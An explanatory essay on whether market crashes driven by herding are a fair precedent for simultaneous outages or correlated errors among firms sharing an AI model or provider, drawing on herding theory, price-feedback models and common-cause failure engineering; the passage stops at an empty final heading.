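# Market crashes driven by herding as a precedent for simultaneous failures among firms that share an AI model or provider

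## The comparison and the terms it needs

A market crash driven by herding is a steep fall in prices that investors deepen by selling at the same time and for much the same reason. In recent years, financial supervisors and researchers have asked whether firms that rely on the same artificial intelligence (AI) model or provider could get into trouble together in a similar way.

In August 2007, several investment funds that ran the same strategies sold their positions at the same time. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the financial system, groups that episode with the October 1987 stock market crash. On 3 September 2026, a routing error at OpenAI shut some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for about half an hour, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's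 Grok also had outages that morning. Duke University's IT office warned in *AI* (2026), a notice on the university's status page, that other applications built on OpenAI's models might fail too, and said the fault was not specific to Duke.

Both times, many organisations ran into difficulty at once. But a fund that sold in August 2007 moved prices against funds that still held similar positions, which gave those funds a reason to sell too. Duke's loss of ChatGPT didn't affect any other customer's access; the error was upstream of all the customers. Most of the difficulty in using the market precedent comes from that difference.

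### What firms share when they share an AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many different jobs. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models. The definition comes from a 2021 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, quoted in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022). Bommasani and colleagues also used the word "homogenization" to describe how the whole field was converging on fewer methods.

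Few banks or insurers train such a model themselves. The cost and complexity are generally prohibitive for non-specialists, according to *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. A bank therefore usually turns to a provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. The bank never holds a copy of the model. Its software sends requests and receives replies through a connection called an API (application programming interface). To get a summary of a loan application, for example, the bank's program sends the document and an instruction to the provider's machines, which run the model and send back the summary.

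Danielsson notes that the most capable products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come only in this form. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A firm can download the weights and run the model on its own computers.

Between the bank's request and the reply lie several layers, and the bank may share any of them with its competitors.

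At the bottom are the cloud and the network: data centres, chips and the connections between them. Firms can share this layer without knowing it, because their suppliers have suppliers. The Financial Stability Board points out that a financial firm takes on cloud exposure indirectly whenever it buys from a specialised AI vendor that itself rents from a cloud company. After the September 2026 outages SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the trouble there reached beyond SpaceXAI's own products. Two banks that pick different AI providers as a precaution may still depend on one building. (The Board judged in 2024 that chips were the most concentrated part of the supply chain and model training the least, with cloud services also on its list. Chips are a slightly different worry, though. An installed chip goes on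 working if its maker stops deliveries.)

The provider's serving software runs on top of the cloud. It accepts requests, passes each one to a machine that can run the model, and returns the answer. OpenAI's routing error seems to have occurred in this layer. Customers can share this layer even when they use different models from the same provider. Anthropic's status page that morning showed errors across several Claude models at once, and the company traced them to its infrastructure.

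Sharing the model itself has another kind of consequence. Firms that put similar questions to one model will tend to get similar answers, mistakes included. A firm that runs a downloaded copy in its own building is protected from the provider's outages, but its answers will still tend to match those of other firms using the model. Customising the model helps only up to a point, since the firms all started from the same core. Even switching to a rival model may add less variety than it appears to. The Financial Stability Board observes that most large language models have the same underlying architecture and that many are trained partly on the same collections of web pages.

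The last layer is the data or news that a firm feeds to the model. Danielsson expects most institutions to rely on the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P. Two very different models that receive the same wrong price can produce the same wrong order. The problem is far older than AI. Danielsson gives the example of a man in uniform who arrived at an inn in Dover in 1814 with the false news that Napoleon was dead. The London market rallied before the hoax was exposed.

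A fault in the cloud, the network or the serving software makes firms stop together, while a fault in the model or the data makes them act alike. This division is rough, because serving software can also damage answers without blocking them. It matters for remedies because a second provider may keep a bank running through an outage and still give it the same bad advice as the first.

### Words for acting alike and for failing together

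"Herding" is a confusing term in this literature because sources define it differently. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) use it only for a trader who disregards private information to follow the market. They distinguish it from "model monoculture", where trades coincide because the traders use the same model, and from market concentration. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), used the word more loosely in a July 2023 speech (*SEC Chair Gensler Speaks About the Financial Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Gensler 2023). He included people who make similar decisions because they get the same signal from a base model or a data company, even if they aren't watching each other. The Financial Stability Board applies the word to an earlier step, when firms imitate each other's choice of model and data.

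In its broad sense, herding is investors acting alike because they follow each other, a common signal or a common rule. These are different explanations, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others, so it is usually worth specifying which is meant. If an experiment showed that language models rarely follow the crowd, that would count against herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, but it would have no bearing on ten funds that put the same question to the same model and get the same answer.

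Amplification is feedback in which the response to a shock makes the shock bigger, as when forced sales lower a price and the lower price forces more sales. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at the same time because a component they share fails, even if the systems don't influence one another. For example, a whole street of houses loses power when one substation trips.

For AI services, it also matters how the component fails. In an outage, the service doesn't answer or returns errors, so everyone can see that something is wrong. In a silent fault, the service keeps running but gives worse or wrong output. For example, a model might start to misread the income figures on loan applications, and the lenders that use it would go on lending because no alarm had gone off. Comparing their results may not reveal the fault either. Danielsson warns that when every institution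 reports the same picture, people take the agreement as evidence, though it may come only from the shared model.

### Five links in a crash

To see how a crash works, suppose twenty funds hold the same share and all follow one rule, which is to sell a tenth of the holding after any day on which the share drops 5%.

1. **A common input.** Bad news takes the price down 5%, and all twenty funds receive that price.
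2. **Similar actions.** Under the rule, all twenty sell the next morning.
3. **A combined effect on something they all share.** One fund's sale would have found buyers easily. Twenty sales at once don't, and the price drops another 5% although no more bad news has arrived.
4. **Feedback.** The new drop sets off the rule again, and the funds sell again.
5. **Losses.** The funds sell for less than the original news warranted. So does anyone else who happens to need cash that week, including people who never heard of the rule.

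Danielsson describes nearly the same process among institutions that run the same AI model. They detect the same risk at the same time and all sell, nobody is left to buy, and the price falls further than the news justifies.

The chain can break at any link. If half of the funds had a rule to buy after a fall, they would all still share an input but would not act alike. If the funds held different shares, they might all sell and barely affect the prices of each other's holdings.

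A plain outage has a shorter causal chain. The shared component fails, its customers stop work, and they bear the losses. No price moves, and one customer's stoppage doesn't cause another's, so the failure has no way to grow. The total loss can still be very large, because a common-cause failure can hurt many firms without any feedback. The damage depends on how many firms use the service, what they use it for and how long the fault lasts.

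In less simple cases, firms that stop together might supply the missing links in at least two ways. The Financial Stability Board describes one way, in which many firms pull the "kill switches" on their automated trading systems at the same moment and their joint withdrawal could deepen a market's stress. Danielsson describes another for cyberattacks, and it also applies to outages. A payment that fails to arrive is a technical nuisance on a calm day, but during a funding panic other banks may read it as a sign that the sender is insolvent, and act accordingly.

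If funds trade on a shared model's answers, all five links could be present even when the model is working normally. But if a law firm and a hospital use it to tidy up their letters, it's hard to see what their combined action would affect. So whether AI services supply the combined effect and the feedback depends on how firms use them, and counting the firms that share a supplier can't settle it.

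### Where the comparison came from

The usual starting point is *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), which Gensler wrote at MIT, before he chaired the SEC, with his research assistant Lily Bailey. The paper came out two years before ChatGPT and dealt with deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Gensler and Bailey accepted that the technology could make finance more efficient and open it to more people. They hypothesized that broad adoption might also raise systemic risk, the risk of damage to the financial system as a whole, by making the system more uniform and interconnected and by leaving gaps in regulation.

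They traced five pathways, which Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, summarises:

- **Data.** "Models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions", they wrote, and they expected crowding and herding to follow.
- **Model design.** Their precedent was the financial sector's dependence on three credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis.
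- **Regulation.** Lightly regulated start-ups would probably adopt deep learning sooner than large banks, and some activity might migrate to them.
- **Algorithmic coordination.** Models at different firms might come to coordinate, and supervisors might be unable to detect it until afterwards.
- **User interfaces.** If many firms' customers took advice from standardised chatbots, the customers themselves could herd, perhaps across a whole class of assets.

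The paper's list of risk factors also included "AI-as-a-Service" providers, so dependence on suppliers was part of the comparison from the beginning. In his 2023 speech, Gensler added that generative AI had made the dangers more likely. He argued that existing guidance on model risk would not be enough even if updated, because it mainly addresses risks inside one firm.

Angelo Calvello, co-founder of an investment firm that uses deep learning, disagreed. He argued in Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* that every manager makes scores of choices about data, architecture and training, which make a monoculture unlikely. He said the real monoculture was the older kind of quantitative investing, and cited August 2007 as proof. His reply concerns managers who build their own models, while the Financial Stability Board's report of November 2024 is largely about firms that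 don't build their own.

The Board discussed shared providers and shared models under separate headings. Under third-party dependencies, it claimed that disruption at a key AI supplier could become a systemic problem, depending on how widely AI spreads through finance, how critical the service is and how easily firms can replace it. It added that nobody had representative data on how central AI was to firms' core business. Under market correlations, it claimed that common models and data could make firms trade, lend and price insurance in similar ways. A shock to these firms could then hit the whole group "as if it were a single institution".

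The Board qualified both claims. It expected a minimal effect on correlations if firms use language models mainly for drafting documents and finding information, and it said AI could even make markets more diverse by helping firms build customised strategies.

Official interest has continued. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) described a follow-up report in which the Board examined how authorities could monitor reliance on a few suppliers. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists concentration and model uniformity among five features of AI that could amplify risk in the financial system. In May 2026, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), an Atlanta Fed conference panel, still asked whether common AI models could drive new forms of herding.

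## Theory of herding and price feedback in markets

A theory of crashes has to explain both why investors act alike and why prices move so far when they do. Economists have mostly studied these problems separately, and imitation and large price moves can each occur without the other. People can copy each other's choice of restaurant for years without moving any price, and funds that don't know of one another can together push a price down.

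### How an information cascade forms

In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores private information and copies those who went before. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, all of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own, so she follows because of A's small initial advantage. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same choice she did. All 100 eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

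The group is harmed because the second person, by setting her tip aside, deprives everyone behind her of it. Banerjee called this a "herd externality," and it arises even though nobody in the story is foolish or wants to conform. If the second person had followed her tip, the rest would have gone to B. The whole group might therefore agree beforehand to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices.

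*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a version that is easier to calculate. Investors decide one after another, in a fixed order, whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets an independent private signal and sees the earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them. The price of investing never changes. Suppose the signals are right 70% of the time, and an investor whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal, which is Banerjee's rule for ties.

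1. The first investor follows her signal, so everyone can read it off her decision.
2. The second investor also follows his own signal. If it agrees with the first, he has no reason not to, and if it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and the tie rule applies. Everyone can now read both signals.
3. If both invested, the third investor knows of two good signals. A bad signal of her own would cancel only one of them, which still leaves a 70% chance that the project is good. She invests whatever her signal is, and so does everyone after her.
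4. If the first two disagreed, their signals cancel out and the third investor starts afresh.

A cascade starts as soon as a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the process repeats with the next pair. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%.

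A longer queue barely improves this, because there is a nearly 99% chance that a cascade has already formed after ten investors. If 101 investors could instead pool their signals and follow the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand.

The tie rule affects how often cascades are wrong. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, tied investors toss a coin, and 24.7% of cascades are wrong at the same accuracy. The third investor has enough reason to follow the first two when they agree, even though the second may have agreed only because of the toss. When signals are weak, following a cascade is hardly better than acting alone. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) calculates that signals with 55% accuracy lead to a wrong cascade 43.4% of the time, while an investor acting alone would be wrong 45% of the time.

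Cascades are also fragile. Even after a thousand people have invested, the evidence behind their decisions amounts to only two more good signals than bad ones. Suppose a public report about as reliable as one private signal comes out against the project. The lead drops to one, so the next investor with a bad signal has balanced evidence and stays out. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought this could explain why fads and booms end abruptly.

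If the investors never watch each other but all get their 70% signal from the same source, they will all be wrong together 30% of the time. That is about twice as often as in the cascade, because even a bad cascade draws on more than one independent signal. Ten banks that query the same AI model are closer to this case than to the cascade.

Bikhchandani and Sharma use "spurious herding" to describe people with similar problems and similar information making similar decisions, as when investors sell shares after interest rates rise. They regard it as efficient. That seems right when investors respond to a fact, such as a rate rise, but it is less reassuring when they share an estimate that may be wrong. They also think it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to tell from trading data whether investors are deliberately copying each other or responding to the same information.

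### Copying to protect a reputation

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) proposes a different motive for herding among investment managers. In its model, some managers are able and receive informative signals, while others receive only noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is able. Able managers tend to reach the same view because their signals all partly reflect the truth, whereas noise differs from one manager to the next. An employer who sees two managers disagree therefore has some reason to doubt their ability.

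A manager who decides after another has a reason to copy him even when her own signal points the other way. If she goes against him and loses money, she looks incompetent, whereas a loss they share looks more like bad luck.

Banerjee points out that the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model profit from convincing someone else that they are right, while the people in his own model keep the full return on their choices. Scharfstein and Stein's model needs only two managers to produce herding, but the able managers' signals must be correlated. Otherwise, observers could not infer anything about ability from a disagreement.

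The argument applies to choosing suppliers as well as shares. If a bank has a bad year, an executive who picked an obscure AI model will face harder questions than one who picked the model every competitor uses.

### Why moving prices get in the way

In both 1992 models, the thousandth buyer pays the same price as the first, which is a weakness when they are applied to a stock market. Bikhchandani and Sharma accept this assumption for cases such as foreign direct investment in a country with a fixed exchange rate, but not for shares or bonds. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) analyzes what happens when the price responds to each trade.

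In a simple example with no dealing costs, a share is worth either $0 or $1 with equal probability, so its price starts at 50 cents. Each trader has a signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. The first trader's signal is good, so he buys. Dealers infer his signal and raise the price to 70 cents. The next trader's signal is bad, which cancels the good one. The share is therefore worth 50 cents to him, and he sells at 70 cents. Had his signal been good, he would have valued the share at about 84 cents and bought. Either way he acts on his own information, because the price already includes everything he could have learned by copying, so no cascade can start.

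This is a strong objection to the simple story, but it depends on what traders are uncertain about. In the example, they know that something has happened to the company and disagree only about whether it is good or bad. Avery and Zemsky find that herding can return if traders are also unsure whether anything has happened at all. This herding need not distort the price, because dealers realise that trades carry less information during a herd and discount them. But if there is also uncertainty about how well informed the other traders are, prices can go badly wrong for a while, because dealers may mistake a run of purchases by poorly informed people for purchases by experts. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews this work and adds that cascades can also return when traders differ in their aversion to risk.

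Uncertainty about the quality of other traders' information is the condition most relevant to shared AI models. If ten funds buy a share after consulting the same model, dealers who assume the funds did ten separate analyses will raise the price too far. Their error would be smaller if they knew the funds had used the same model.

The fixed-price model applies fairly well to one AI decision, the choice of provider. A provider doesn't usually raise its list price each time another bank signs up, so no price rise offsets the temptation to treat other banks' choices as evidence of quality. Cascade theory may therefore explain how firms come to share a model better than it explains what they do in the market afterwards.

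### How selling leads to more selling

A lower price normally attracts buyers, which limits the fall, but sometimes it prompts more selling or deters buyers. If bad news takes 4% off a share price, and every fall sets off enough selling to cause another half as large, the 4% leads to 2%, then 1%, and so on, for a total of 8%. More generally, if each fall causes another k times as large, and k is less than 1, the original shock grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − k). The factor is 2 when k is 0.5 and 5 when k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the falls continue until something else stops them, such as a new group of buyers.

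Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, examined portfolio insurance, a form of rule-based selling that was common before the 1987 crash. An insured fund limits its losses by selling shares for cash as the market drops, in amounts set by its rule. Other investors see the lower price but don't know who is selling or why. Some conclude that the sellers must have bad news, so they lower their own estimate of the shares' value and buy less than they otherwise would have at that price.

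If enough investors reason like this, demand shrinks as the price falls. There may then be no nearby price at which buyers and sellers match, so the market drops abruptly to a much lower one. A fairly small amount of insured money can be enough to cause this. The same sales would do much less harm if the funds announced them in advance, because buyers could see that the orders were mechanical. So k depends on what the buyers know as well as on the rule.

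Gennotte and Leland's buyers still draw conclusions from other people's trades, but a common limit on risk can force investors to sell even when they draw no such conclusions. Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred, and banks commonly keep it within a limit tied to their capital. If that limit equals its capital, a bank with $10 million of capital and $100 million of shares is exactly at the limit when the estimated bad-day loss is 10%. If the market becomes more volatile and the estimate rises to 12.5%, the bank can hold only $80 million of shares and has to sell the other $20 million, although it hasn't lost anything yet.

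Other banks that have the same kind of limit and estimate risk from the same recent prices will sell on the same day. Their sales move the price, which raises the next estimate of volatility and tightens the limit again. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics*, modelled a market with such limits and found that they could magnify shocks to prices. The limit may be sensible for any one bank, but it causes trouble when most of the possible buyers are subject to it too.

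*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) added borrowed money to the theory by connecting how easily traders can sell an asset with how easily they can borrow against it. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, bought with $90 million of borrowed money. Its equity, what would be left after repaying the loan, is $10 million, and the lender requires that the shares be worth no more than ten times the equity. Suppose also that many similar funds hold the same shares, and that the price drops by 1% when each fund sells $18 million worth, with smaller sales having a proportionally smaller effect.

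| Price fall | Value of the fund's shares | Equity | Most it may hold | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (bad news) | $98.0m | $8.0m | $80.0m | $18.0m |
| 1% (the funds' own sales) | $79.2m | $7.2m | $72.0m | $7.2m |
| 0.4% (the funds' own sales) | $71.7m | $6.9m | $69.1m | $2.6m |

The bad news cost the fund $2 million, but it had to sell $18 million of shares because every dollar of equity supports ten dollars of holdings. By the end, the price had fallen about 3.6%, including the 2% caused by the news. If there were fewer buyers and the same sales moved the price twice as far, the total fall would be more than 7%. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this process a loss spiral.

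They also describe a margin spiral, in which a nervous lender lowers the limit on the fund's holdings relative to its equity. If the lender responds to the first fall by allowing holdings of only eight times equity, the fund may keep $64 million of shares and must sell $34 million worth at once. Whether the lender tightens depends on what it knows, much as portfolio insurance depends on what buyers know. A lender who can't tell that a price is only temporarily low will probably see a riskier asset, while one who could tell would have no reason to tighten and might even lend more.

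None of the funds in the table imitated anyone. Each manager looked at the share price and the fund's own loan agreement, and may well have thought the share was a bargain in the third round. The managers could have bought it for different reasons. The loss spiral requires only that the funds hold the same asset, have borrowed against it and make up a large enough part of the market.

By the same reasoning, imitation without debt or selling rules may do little harm. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that somebody must buy every share a herd sells, so the herd can't include the whole market. How far the price falls depends on who is left to buy and whether they have cash.

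### Running or staying when AI decides

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI worsens existing weaknesses, including leverage and a shortage of ready cash, and makes crises faster and more severe. In their model, institutions that face a shock choose whether to stay or to run, which means selling, calling in loans and withdrawing funding. Running becomes more attractive as more of the others run, a property called strategic complementarity.

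Danielsson and Uthemann use a global game, a model in which each institution gets its own slightly inaccurate signal of how bad conditions are and runs if the signal is worse than some threshold. They find that if AI makes these private signals more accurate, that alone does not change the threshold.

An example simpler than their model gives the intuition. Let θ be the strength of the market. An institution that stays receives θ minus the share of institutions that run, and one that runs receives nothing. An institution whose reading of θ is exactly at the threshold has no idea whether the others' readings are mostly above or below its own, so on average it expects half of them to run. Staying is then worth θ − ½, which makes ½ the threshold. If everyone's readings become ten times more accurate, the institution at the threshold still expects half to run, so the threshold stays at ½.

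Two other changes do matter in this example. The threshold rises if staying too long becomes more expensive. If the loss from other institutions' running doubles, the threshold rises from ½ to 1, and institutions run from markets where they would have stayed before.

A fast competitor can push a firm to sell quickly, since the first to sell gets the best price. Danielsson gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 left its banks selling off the same shares. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. He also argues that private firms' AI will be more likely to pull out of a market if official help seems likely to come too late.

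The other change is to give every institution the same reading and tell them all that it is the same. For any θ between 0 and 1, an institution should now stay if the others stay and run if the others run. Both outcomes are stable, and the market's condition no longer determines which one occurs.

Danielsson expects AI systems to influence each other in such situations without communicating. One withdraws funds, prices move, and the others treat the movement as information and follow. He accepts that they could instead all keep their funds in place, in which case AI would steady the market and might even buy, but he thinks shared models make a crisis more likely. The example doesn't support that conclusion, because identical models could just as easily all stay. Whether they would depends on how the particular systems behave.

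All of this also assumes that institutions let AI make the decision, or at least act on its advice very quickly. Danielsson notes that treasuries, which manage a bank's cash and funding, are already among the largest users of AI there. But a treasury can use AI heavily for forecasts and still require a person to approve a large sale.

### A formula for AI risk

Meng and Chen (2026) go further and put a number on the danger. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* shares its main title with the report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, but is a separate work. They calculate a "systemic risk coupling", r = φρβ / λ, from four quantities:

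- φ is the share of institutions that use AI.
- ρ measures how far the errors in AI signals are common to all users.
- β is the strength of feedback from a wrong price to the asset's real value. A company whose shares fall may have to pay more for credit, for instance, and so becomes worth less.
- λ is the price impact of trading.

Losses in extreme events then grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − r), the same form as the multiplier for repeated selling. If β is zero, so is r, and shared errors still make prices more volatile but nothing amplifies them. Meng and Chen say this result holds only within their class of models. Forced selling by indebted funds can amplify a shock even if the asset's real value never changes.

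The paper's main estimates are 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ and 0.28 for β. It arrives at an r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The three estimates multiply to only about 0.12, so the result depends heavily on λ, which the paper defines inconsistently. Its list of parameters defines λ as the inverse of market depth, so λ is high when trades move prices a lot, but elsewhere the text calls λ market depth itself. Under the listed definition, the formula makes a market safer when sales move its prices further, which is the opposite of what happens to the indebted funds. The percentages are hard to rely on until the definition of λ is resolved.

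The model's results also depend heavily on its assumptions about investors. The market has one risky asset, and dealers adjust its price in proportion to the orders they receive. AI users share part of their error, while human investors' errors are completely independent. Real analysts read the same news and talk to each other, so replacing them with AI would add less correlation than the model implies.

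Meng and Chen also assume that managers lose skill as they rely on AI, which makes it harder to stop using it. They adopt Scharfstein and Stein's assumption that managers fear for their jobs if they depart from the consensus. If this pressure is strong enough, a mixed market can suddenly become one that AI dominates.

Meng and Chen tested the theory using quarterly reports of US institutions' shareholdings. The average similarity between portfolios, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period to the end of 2022. The increase is real but small, and AI is only one possible reason for it. They tried to isolate AI's effect statistically and call the result suggestive. Quarterly reports also can't show whether funds sold together within a day. The paper's figures for price movements within crash days come from the model itself.

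In a simulation with 500 institutions, the largest fall in price was 13.8% when AI use and shared error were low and 39.8% when both were high. When the simulated institutions chose for themselves whether to use AI, its use levelled off at about 40%, well short of the 70% behind the headline estimate. Slowing trading down made matters worse, which complicates any simple argument that speed is the problem. The fast AI traders withdrew, and the slower ones couldn't replace them.

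They say β is the quantity they have measured least directly. They inferred it from how long prices stay away from estimates of real value, but a gap can also persist because investors take time to learn. They suggest that an outage at an AI vendor could allow a better test, since it would remove the AI predictions for reasons unrelated to the market.

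## Theory of failures from a shared component

In the market models, crashes happen even though prices arrive, orders go through, and the selling rules work as their designers intended. Reliability engineers, by contrast, study equipment that breaks, and one of their oldest problems is a backup that fails along with the equipment it backs up.

### How engineers treat common-cause failures

Suppose a chemical plant has two pressure sensors that read through the same pipe fitting. The second sensor is there to raise the alarm if the first fails. If solids clog the fitting, neither sensor detects a dangerous rise, even though both work. A technician who calibrates both sensors wrongly causes the same failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, uses a similar example and splits the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault,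 here the clog or the technician's mistake. The coupling factor is what exposes several devices to that fault, such as a common location, design, software or maintenance crew.

A bank can do little about root causes inside an AI provider, such as a fault in OpenAI's routing software. But it has some control over coupling factors, because it chooses its suppliers and can ask what they have in common.

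Engineers have no agreed definition of a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest that Smith and Watson's 1980 definition may be the most comprehensive. It requires the failures to be "first-in-line", meaning that each device fails directly from the shared cause and not from another device's failure. Engineers call it a cascading failure when one failure causes the next. The failures must also happen within a critical period, such as the length of a flight. Two AI providers that go down a week apart cause little trouble for a bank that can switch between them.

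*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for teams of AI agents inside one organisation. Its "monoculture collapse" occurs when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The paper lists this separately from cascading failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others, and from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors.

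The most common way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a device's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of the device's failures that come from a shared cause. (It has nothing to do with the β in Meng and Chen's formula for AI risk.)

Suppose a bank has two AI providers, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Suppose instead that outages at a cloud company they both rent from cause a tenth of each provider's downtime. Those outages stop both providers at once 0.1% of the time, and the providers' separate faults coincide another 0.008% of the time. The bank then loses both for about nine and a half hours a year, roughly eleven times as long as if the outages were independent.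 Adding a third provider that rents from the same cloud company would reduce that by less than an hour.

Some safety devices have faults that stay hidden until the next inspection, which makes them more like an AI model with a silent fault. For two such devices, either of which is enough to do the job, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that neither works when needed as approximately

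[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where τ is the time between inspections. If each device develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, inspections are annual and β is 10%, the result is about 0.0011. Roughly 90% of that comes from the second term, the shared cause. Inspecting twice as often halves this term. A bank that regularly tests its model against cases with known answers would likewise shorten the life of a silent fault, even if it could do nothing to prevent one.

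β is hard to estimate. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses a checklist of 37 questions, which gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores look arbitrary. There is no particular reason to expect the value for two AI providers to fall in that range. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every device, which suits a total outage better than one that affects only some regions or customers.

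### Separate authors, common mistakes

Separate suppliers can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers had hoped to protect critical systems through N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the system uses the output that a majority of the versions agree on. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

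*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a separate program they trusted.

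Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

A shared classroom doesn't explain the result, because the common faults involved programs from both universities. Some faults came from mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors on a computer with limited precision. The student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes.

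About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may catch one-off slips but leave subtler errors that people tend to share. The second possibility is a concern for AI because, if providers test their models on the same public benchmarks, the remaining errors could be the ones those benchmarks miss, and they could be similar across providers.

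The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. Supporters of voting still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs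 made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. A vote can override one bad program but can't correct an error that two of the three members share. A bank that checks one model's answers against another's can expect a similar partial benefit. Ron and colleagues did not test outages, so the experiment has no bearing on them.

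### When it matters that failures coincide

Suppose each of 100 firms fails on 1% of days. An average of one firm fails per day, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared cause. But with a shared cause, all 100 firms fail on the same days and none fail on the others. A firm that cares only about its own failures has no reason to prefer independent failures to shared ones.

If harm is proportional to the number of firms that fail, society is no worse off when 100 firms share a cause of failure than when they fail independently. A shared cause is worse if harm rises faster than the number of failures. Suppose harm grows with the square of that number, so that two simultaneous failures are four times as bad as one. The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average. If each firm independently has a 1% chance of failing, the average number of failures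 is 1 and the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, so expected harm is 0.99 + 1, or about 2. If one shared cause has a 1% chance of making all 100 firms fail, expected harm is 1% of 100², which is 100.

Even a little sharing has a large effect. If a tenth of each firm's failures come from the shared cause, expected harm is nearly 12.

A shared service might also be more reliable than anything the firms could run themselves. To bring expected harm back down to 2, it would have to be fifty times as reliable as the systems it replaced, failing on only one day in 5,000, or about once in 14 years.

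It is only an assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of firms failing. Harm may well rise quickly when customers of a failed firm can normally go to a competitor, or when the firms would otherwise lend each other cash and staff. But a shared failure can also be easier to repair, because one fix at the provider restores all 100 firms, while 100 separate faults each need their own. If harm grew only with the square root of the number failing, a shared cause would produce less expected harm than separate causes, 0.1 compared with about 0.77.

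### How many independent decisions are there?

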